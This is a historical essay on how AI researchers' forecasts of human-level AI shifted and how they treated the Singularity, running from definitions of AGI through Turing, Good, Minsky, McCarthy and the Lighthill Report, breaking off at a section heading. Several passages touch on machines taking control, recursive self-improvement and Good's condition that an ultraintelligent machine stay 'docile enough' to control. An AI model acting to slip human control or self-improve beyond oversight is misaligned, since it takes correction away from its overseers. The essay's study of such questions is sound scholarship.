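# How leading AI researchers' expectations of human-level AI changed, and how they treated the idea of the Singularity, 1950 to 2026

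## What human-level AI, AGI and the Singularity mean, and how to read a forecast

Human-level AI means machines that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, and building it is the oldest goal of artificial intelligence research. Since 1950, well-known researchers have said when they expect it, and their dates have moved both earlier and later. The idea of the Singularity has accompanied this goal for most of that time. It is the hypothesis that technology will change so fast, usually because of machines smarter than people, that nobody can predict human affairs any longer and life cannot go on as before. Some AI researchers have argued for it, some against it, and others have kept their work apart from it.

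In AI research, a timeline is a stated expectation of when some AI capability will arrive. Comparing timelines across more than seventy years is hard, mostly because forecasters are often predicting different things.

### What the dates refer to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the newer name for the goal, means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, but more precise definitions differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ties AGI in its charter to "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt something close to this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, but concede that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. They split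 cognition into ten domains, adapt psychological tests designed for people, and give each system a percentage score, which was 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for its successor GPT-5. The company Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" in 2023, on which the usual threshold for AGI is the performance of the median person. Its researchers followed this with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI should match. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, adopt the median threshold in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) and add that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are.

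DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis use the term AGI differently. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports an interview in which Legg described minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people typically do, and full AGI as covering the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis uses "AGI" for something close to Legg's full AGI. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he proposes training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029. That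 is close to the 2028 date by which Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance, but if minimal AGI arrived then, Legg's estimate would put full AGI at about 2031 to 2034, so the two forecasts don't clearly agree.

Surveys of researchers are mostly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term with two common definitions. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues, who survey AI researchers, define it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's definition is much harder to meet, and it is what HLMI now usually means. Even specialists can confuse the two, as Sarma and colleagues do when they give both definitions but in one passage attach the easier one to Grace's results. Wording alone can move the answer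 by decades, as in Grace's 2023 survey, where the middle estimate was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the "full automation of labor".

Since about 2025, much of the argument has shifted to a narrower event, the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts when several milestones along the way will be reached. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This milestone applies the same test to research, so a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines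 Update* (2026) adds Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's charts use the label "AGI" for TED-AI.

These definitions are clear but hard to measure because they describe a choice a company might make. One common measure is the length of coding task an AI can complete, but in August the group admitted that it did not know what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

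An AI could in principle pass the SAR test while still failing at work that an ordinary employee does every day. This matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably take over the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If software gains alone are enough, rapid acceleration could start before any machine matches people in every area. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who covered the November 2026 forecasts in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that TED-AI would follow SAR quickly. His conclusion assumes that self-improvement works that fast.

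Superintelligence ranks above all of these and means an intellect far above the best humans in practically every field. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) more strictly, as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years using 2010 technology. They grant that a machine at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be superintelligent already, but place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

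Forecasts that use the same term can still refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector appeared two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. So a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

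### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The word "Singularity" has been used at least as inconsistently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues for one version of the idea, sorted its uses into three schools in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

Accelerating change is the school of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology help produce further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the coming decades. The strong form holds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

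The event-horizon sense of "Singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In this sense, the Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than ours, whether computers or people with brain implants, make the future different in kind from anything we know. A stronger version of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

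The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would rapidly improve themselves. Intelligence produces technology, and if that technology improves intelligence, each gain can lead to another. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop the process.

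Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the strong claims contradict each other. Anyone who extends the historical curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that Vinge's strong claim rules out, and is assuming far slower progress than an intelligence explosion would bring. Objections to Kurzweil's curves therefore do not address Good's argument, and Yudkowsky himself accepts that argument while doubting the curves. He also listed, with some irritation, a fourth meaning that people pick up at third hand, in which a crowd of "crazy nerds" expects some unspecified huge event. Some dismissals of "the Singularity" may be aimed at that meaning.

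Accelerating change is the only version of the Singularity that doesn't require a machine of human ability, because AI is just one more point on its curve. Vinge's horizon and Good's explosion both require an intelligence beyond the human one, though not necessarily a computer, since enhanced human brains would also suffice in Vinge's and Yudkowsky's accounts. A computer would have to surpass humans at least in designing AI, so believers in an explosion have come to care more about the date for automated research than the date for AGI.

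"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical sense. When something grows in proportion to its size, dx/dt = kx, it grows exponentially, as x = x₀e^(kt), and eventually becomes enormous but is finite on every date. If the proportional growth rate also rises with x, as in dx/dt = kx², the solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). That point is the singularity. Genewein and colleagues call such growth hyperbolic and note that recursive self-improvement could in theory produce it. They add that frictions in real systems usually bend the curve into an S long before then, and that nobody knows where those frictions will set in for AI research. They also accept that most people now use the word loosely, for any very fast take-off.

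### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast is a single year, which doesn't show how sure the speaker is. A range is a little more informative, but "two to three years" without a confidence level could express near certainty or a hunch. "I am 90% confident that it falls between 2030 and 2070" states the confidence level, and if the speaker made many such forecasts, readers could check whether about 90% of them were right.

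Other forecasters give a probability by a date. A forecaster's median year is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and Legg's median for minimal AGI is 2028. Headlines tend to turn this into "AGI in 2028", although his forecast also gives a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. Two people can share a median and still disagree widely about later years. One may be almost sure of arrival by 2035, while the other thinks the wait could last a century if present methods fail by then.

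Many forecasts have conditions attached, which people tend to drop when they repeat the forecast. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies do slow down, a later arrival would not refute them. Some survey questions ask respondents to assume that the event will happen before 2100. A respondent might give arrival before 2100 a 70% chance and, assuming it, name 2050 as the median year. Their chance of arrival by 2050 is then half of 70%, or 35%, and their unconditional median is some way beyond 2050. A respondent who gives arrival before 2100 less than a 50% chance has no unconditional median this century, whatever their conditional answer.

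Researchers often say how many years away something is, and the number of years left falls by one each year even if they don't change their minds. Suppose a researcher said "25 years away" in 2015 and "10 years away" in 2025. The forecast fell by 15 years, but the predicted date moved only from 2040 to 2035, so ten of those years are the passage of time and five are a change of view. The table compares this researcher with two others who gave the same first answer.

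| Said in 2015 | Said in 2025 | Change in distance | Implied date | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 10 years | 15 years less | 2040, then 2035 | 5 years earlier |
| 25 years | 15 years | 10 years less | 2040, then 2040 | none |
| 25 years | 25 years | none | 2040, then 2050 | 10 years later |

The third researcher sounds the most consistent but has postponed the event by a decade. Sarma and colleagues report a similar pattern in old predictions, which tended to put AGI some 15 to 25 years away whenever people made them, though they warn that the data are limited. People also round their estimates, saying "ten years" when they mean anything from seven to fifteen, so a five-year shift in the implied date may not reflect a real change in expectations.

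### What would count as distancing

Mainstream researchers could have played down the Singularity in three ways, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Rejection is the easiest to document, because the researcher says in a signed text or a recorded talk that the Singularity will not happen or that the argument for it fails. The remaining question is which of the three senses the researcher meant. A researcher who gives reasons for rejecting the idea is also taking it seriously, so a reasoned rejection is weaker evidence of playing the idea down than a one-line joke is.

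Silence is the hardest to interpret. Almost no technical papers in computer science mention the Singularity, so its absence from one proves nothing. Silence becomes meaningful when the subject was clearly relevant, as when an interviewer asked about the Singularity and got no answer, or a textbook chapter on the future of AI didn't mention it. The best evidence is a researcher later admitting that they held a view and kept it to themselves.

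A researcher who renames the idea discusses machines that build better machines, or a future that people can't foresee, without using the word "Singularity". Showing this requires a text that describes one of the three senses, and some sign that the author knew the word and avoided it. Without that sign, the author may have chosen a phrase such as "recursive self-improvement" just because it describes a mechanism more exactly. The evidence against distancing comes from researchers who discussed the Singularity by name and at length, whichever side they took.

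Mainstream researchers are best identified by professional standing, meaning technical work in AI that other researchers took up, together with a post at a university or a major laboratory, or an honour such as the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Defining the mainstream by its opinions would exclude anyone who took the Singularity seriously, so the mainstream would be dismissive by definition. Founders of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky easily meet the test of professional standing, as do Hassabis and Legg, who did research before and while they ran a company. Sam Altman and Elon Musk head AI companies but are not researchers. Vinge and Yudkowsky matter as advocates to whom researchers responded. Kurzweil is a borderline case, since he did real engineering work on machine reading and speech but became the public face of the Singularity through his books.

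A researcher's standing also changes, so it has to be judged at the date of the statement. Legg was finishing a doctorate in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind two years later. His student writing is evidence of what a newcomer could think at the time, but little evidence of what the field's leaders thought.

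## 1950 to 1973: the founders' forecasts and the first argument for an intelligence explosion

Alan Turing had worked out the mathematical theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, and by 1950 he was at the University of Manchester, which ran one of the first such machines. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

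That is a much weaker claim than human-level AI by 2000. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, so a machine could meet Turing's forecast and still lose most games, and five minutes of typed conversation would not test most human abilities. The storage he specified was about 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine, and ordinary personal computers had that much by 2000. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

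In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing gave a date about half a century later than his 1950 forecast. The Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/6* lists the other speakers as the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed that it would take at least 100 years. The 1950 forecast was for a short test with an average interrogator and the 1952 remark was for an unrestricted one, so the two statements don't show that he had changed his mind.

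Turing wrote in 1950 that "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs", because conjectures suggest useful lines of research. His friend and fellow logician Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, called it propaganda meant to make philosophers and scientists take machine intelligence seriously. In a 1951 lecture quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. He gave no date for that.

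### What the first programs could do

Turing had no thinking programs to cite, but other researchers soon did. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard treatise on logic. Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself until it played better than he did. In the early 1960s two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote programs that did mathematics. James Slagle's solved first-year calculus integrals, and Daniel Bobrow's solved algebra problems stated in simple English.

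The statistician I. J. Good reported in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that a few machine proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which compares the triangle with its own mirror image and needs no extra lines. The proof was new to the programmers, but Pappus of Alexandria had found it in antiquity.

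Researchers had a reason to think such results would generalise. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. According to this history, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find these in chess as easily as anywhere else. Many also expected psychologists to work out how people think within a few years. In 1961, Marvin Minsky of MIT said that the IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it.

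These programs' success on small, carefully chosen problems was weak evidence about large ones. They searched through possible steps, using rules of thumb to skip the unpromising ones. If each step offers 10 choices, a five-step proof means searching up to 100,000 sequences, but a twenty-step proof means up to 10²⁰. The rules of thumb reduced these numbers, but not enough for long problems. Bobrow's program had no knowledge of the things its algebra problems described. It matched sentences to a small set of patterns and failed on wording outside them. The same lack of knowledge hindered machine translation, and in 1966 an American advisory committee found no usable machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any.

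### Simon, Newell and Minsky

Simon and Newell made their best-known forecasts in a talk that Simon gave in November 1957 and that they published under both names the next year. They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. They also made the broader claim that "in a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon gave no date for this, but he probably meant decades, given the forecasts around it.

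The chess forecast came true in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. That was almost 40 years after the talk, about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted. The win did not bring what many of their colleagues had expected of it. Deep Blue relied on special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. Master-level chess turned out to need far less of human intelligence than people had assumed.

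Simon's most quoted forecast is that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do. He wrote this in 1960 and reprinted it in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Many writers cite only the book, which makes the deadline look like 1985 instead of 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon went on to list work that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage that firms would automate the tasks at which machines were relatively best.

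Comparative advantage is a good reason to read Simon's forecast more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim much smaller. It explains why two parties divide up work even if one of them is better at everything. Simon's list therefore reflects what he thought would be profitable in 1980, while his sentence about any work still reflects what he thought would be technically possible. He seems to have been forecasting machines with the full range of human abilities, but not high-level machine intelligence in Katja Grace's sense, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better at every task.

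Minsky was less exact about dates. In 1961, at 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. This had not happened when he died in 2016, but he had said only that it might. He was more definite in 1967, when he said he was convinced that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his forecast was for 1992 to 1997, when most compartments of intellect were still outside the machine's realm.

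The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* in November 1970, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself at fantastic speed and reach genius level in a few months. According to Darrach, other researchers thought 15 years more likely.

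Minsky denied saying it, and he had good reason to complain about the article in general. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months by itself when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Both McCorduck and the historian Daniel Crevier mention Minsky's written rebuttal, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said Darrach had made the quotation up. He also recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that human-level AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981, so it is poor evidence of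 what he thought in 1970. The signed statement of 1967 is much better evidence, and its forecast of "within a generation" was much longer than three to eight years.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

None of these forecasts used the word "singularity". Its present sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 memorial article, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's recollection is a single sentence, and von Neumann left no text of his own on the subject. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word, notes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seems to have been thinking of normal progress and not of a superhuman intellect.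 That puts the remark closest to the school of accelerating change.

The argument about smarter machines came from Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German naval codes during the Second World War and later became a prominent Bayesian statistician. He first made it in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the text is about neurons and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. Near the end, Good wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they could have it design a better one. At that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, was "to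 give them the aim of serving human beings".

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the best-known version of the argument for an intelligence explosion in only a few sentences. Each step depends on premises that Good mostly left unstated.

1. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument assumes that people can build such a machine in the first place.
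2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine would be better at it than any human designer. This follows directly from the definition.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to design a better machine. This assumes that the first machine isn't already close to the best possible one, and that greater skill in design yields a noticeably better product.
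4. The better machine could do the same again, and so on. For this to become an "intelligence explosion", the gains must not shrink too quickly. If every generation improved on the last by 10%, the fiftieth would be about 107 times as capable as the first. If the first improvement were 10 points and each later one half the size of the one before, all of them together would never add up to more than 20 points.
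5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. This needs short generations as well as large gains. Good expected electronic parts to run about a million times as fast as neurons, but designing a machine quickly doesn't help much if building and testing it takes years.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

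People often drop the last condition when they quote Good, which makes his warning read like a promise. The collection of quotes from his paper on organism.earth, for example, ends the passage at "need ever make".

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers took Good's few sentences as the basic argument for the Singularity. He found that the argument is valid only with the added premise that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain beyond a certain size becomes too hard to organise, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor of the book in which he wrote this added a different objection in brackets, that some scientific problems may be so hard that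 even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

Good had a separate reason to expect a sudden change. In his 1958 lecture he said that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near some critical size, and that people would then go very quickly from having no good machine to having many excellent ones. He valued AI research on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His premise about critical size now looks wrong, because computers became very useful long before they approached human intelligence.

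### Good's dates

Good gave several dates between 1958 and 1970, and the thing he was dating changed a little each time.

| Year | What Good forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1988) |
| 1962 | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", and the explosion that follows | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of the twentieth century |
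| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Good's 1958 estimate of 20 years assumed that somebody would build the machine within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. If he meant a 60% chance, and 20 years was his middle estimate, then he gave only a 30% chance of success by the end of 1978. His 1962 date had no such condition. He offered it as a guess "for what it is worth" and put the cost at between about $50 million and $5 billion. He reasoned that the hard part was to match the intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to get that far and only about a million to produce people. After that, matching a human baby's intelligence would mostly be a matter of expense.

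In 1962 Good's forecast date was 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 it was 1994, 24 years away, though he was as sure as before of the argument for an intelligence explosion.

### How AI researchers received the argument

Good published his 1965 paper in *Advances in Computers*, an academic series, and gave Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory as his addresses. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineering meeting in January 1963. Only about four of its more than fifty pages discuss ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the rest is a theory of how groups of neurons represent meaning, so a reader could easily have taken it for a paper about something else.

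Direct replies to Good's argument from AI researchers are hard to find. Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and the next substantial treatment seems to have been his own, in 1970. The few comparable statements from leading researchers disagree with each other. In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, considered what to do if machines became smarter than people and started to take over. Judging from the machines of the time, he thought this problem was "a long way in the future" and might never arise.

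Minsky's view was much closer to Good's. In a 1966 article for *Scientific American* he wrote that programs with a real capacity to improve themselves would set off a rapid evolutionary process, and that the world would not be the same afterwards, though it was hard to tell how near this was. So the second half of the disputed *Life* quotation, about a machine that educates itself to genius level, exaggerates an idea that Minsky had published. In this period at least one founder of the field discussed an intelligence explosion openly, Shannon doubted that it was near, and most researchers wrote nothing about it.

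### The dissenters, and how typical the optimists were

Shannon was sceptical of rapid progress more generally. In a 1961 panel discussion he said that computers and brains work in very different ways, and that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer. He suspected that people would find such a machine very hard to invent. At the same event John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, gave a cautious talk about what computers could do. McCarthy told him his general picture was almost completely false, and Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

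The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough case against the optimists in a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that work on games, translation and problem solving had in each case succeeded quickly at first and then stalled. He argued that this happened because people rely on abilities that a program following explicit rules lacks. A good chess player notices the promising part of the board without checking every move, and a listener understands an ambiguous word from the situation without going through its possible meanings. He concluded that more work on the same kind of program would not lead to human-level AI.

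Dreyfus weakened his case with careless wording, often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the rule-based programs of the time. He was largely right about those programs, but digital computers that learn from examples later did many of the things he had called impossible. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he concluded that its objections were mostly correct and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that hindsight may have helped. AI researchers enjoyed Dreyfus's 1967 loss to MacHack, a chess program from MIT, but they hardly answered his arguments at the time, and when they did, they often misrepresented him.

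It is harder to tell whether Simon and Minsky were typical. In his review, Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but finds that people now exaggerate it, partly because they quote the same few forecasts without the context. The vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who planned for people and computers to work together, was one of the more cautious researchers. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group that didn't expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980, and he allowed that this might come 10 or 500 years after his own system had been developed.

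But Muehlhauser also looked for pessimistic forecasts by early AI scientists and, in the time he had, found none besides Shannon's. Pierce said he was no expert on computers. McCarthy probably belongs with the optimists, since the roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The majority, who left no forecasts, could have been optimists or pessimists. The first direct evidence of their views is a 1972 poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, in which most of the 67 computer scientists who answered put adult human-level machines more than twenty years away.

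## 1973 to 1999: the AI winters, caution about dates, and the naming of the Singularity

In 1972 the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill for an outside opinion on AI. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, said he had no previous knowledge of the field. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers and finished his survey in July. The council published it with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

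The council had an interest in the answer. The AI group at Edinburgh was pressing it to buy an American computer, and according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was already worried about costs. The Royal Society also cites the historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which found that the council gave Lighthill a fairly strong steer towards the conclusion it expected.

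### Lighthill's argument and its effects

Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which was building robots. He used "robot" for any program that imitates a human ability without doing a useful job, including chess programs. He thought that automation and brain modelling had achieved respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped, and that they would do better as parts of engineering and psychology. Because he thought the work on robots had failed, he saw no good reason to treat AI as a single field.

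His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that had made the programs of the 1960s fail on long problems. Programs worked only when programmers put in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Machines could learn to recognise words spoken by many people if the vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits. The best chess programs played like a good English club player, and their skill came from people who had worked out how to score a position. A general-purpose program, he wrote, "seems as remote as ever".

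Lighthill also complained about forecasts. Most researchers he consulted admitted to disappointment, and the failure of other people's inflated predictions had embarrassed them further. Yet in 1972 "able and respected scientists", whom he did not name, still wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill correctly judged that highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, were unrealistic before the end of the century.

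Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that Lighthill's middle category was basic research, with its own aim of finding the principles behind intelligent behaviour. Donald Michie of Edinburgh objected that Lighthill had not asked for the views of the leading Americans, whose country put at least twenty times as much effort into the subject. John McCarthy made a similar case in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, and added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But he conceded that inventors of supposedly universal problem-solving methods had published predictions with dates attached, and that these had failed. He asked them to state their hopes in "a more guarded form" next time. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that a chess program would play better than a strong amateur by 1978, and he lost.

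According to a standard account quoted by Muehlhauser, the British government used the report as grounds for ending support for AI in all but two universities, and the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also reduced its funding, but Congress had separately told it to pay for research with a direct military purpose. Histories disagree about how bad this first AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher who later wrote a history of the field, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up.

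### "Five to 500 years"

McCarthy's best-known remark about dates comes from the same period. The earliest version Muehlhauser could find was in a 1977 article, where McCarthy said that human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years. McCarthy had given the same range five years earlier, in a letter to Michie preserved in his computer files from Stanford. On 21 April 1972, he wrote that the time needed "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years" (McCarthy, 1972). Lighthill had not yet finished his survey, so McCarthy's caution can't have been a response to it.

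McCarthy (1972) gave his reasons more fully in notes filed on 30 December. He explained that nobody could give a definite date because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. The field needed at least one stroke of genius, after which human-level AI might follow within a few years or might take many more discoveries. He was making a case for continued DARPA funding, and a vague date suits someone asking for long-term money. But he had given Michie the same range privately eight months earlier, so he probably believed it. His 1975 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, maintained this position, saying that no one could design a programme likely to produce high general intelligence "in a specific time". He compared the difficulty to that of using DNA to create an artificial animal with specified properties.

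The remark changed as people repeated it. A 1978 article applied the five to 500 years to domestic robots, and Minsky retold the range as four to 400. McCarthy did not say in any of these versions which part of the range was most likely. The estimate of five to 500 years could be proved wrong only if human-level AI arrived before 1977 or had still not arrived by 2472.

### The expert-systems boom and the second winter

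Programs with a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject, the kind Lighthill had said would work, became a business in the 1980s. These expert systems applied large sets of if-then rules, which programmers usually wrote by interviewing specialists. One called R1 worked out the parts needed for each customer's order at the computer maker DEC, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. AI industry sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

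Very little of this excitement concerned human-level AI. Muehlhauser reviewed the press coverage and histories and concluded that the promises were mostly about commercially useful, specialised programs. Senior researchers were already worried. Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, told *Fortune* that the systems relied on programming techniques some twenty years old, which had become practical only because computers were cheaper. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) describes companies demonstrating some of the first commercial products at the 1984 convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. At the same convention, the researcher Drew McDermott chaired a panel on the danger of a collapse, which he called an "AI Winter". The panel feared that pessimism among researchers would spread to the press and then to research funders.

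The collapse began about three years later. Ordinary workstations had become fast enough to replace the expensive specialised computers that many AI companies depended on. Firms also found that large sets of rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rule-writers had not foreseen. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline about a bright outlook giving way to "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks".

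Two rounds of disappointment left researchers reluctant to give dates. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three of human-level AI, or something like it, made between 1971 and 1992. Two are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one is by the AI researcher David Waltz. The true number is higher because the collection omits some forecasts, including one Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Still, three in two decades is few for a field whose founders had given dates freely.

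### Working under other names

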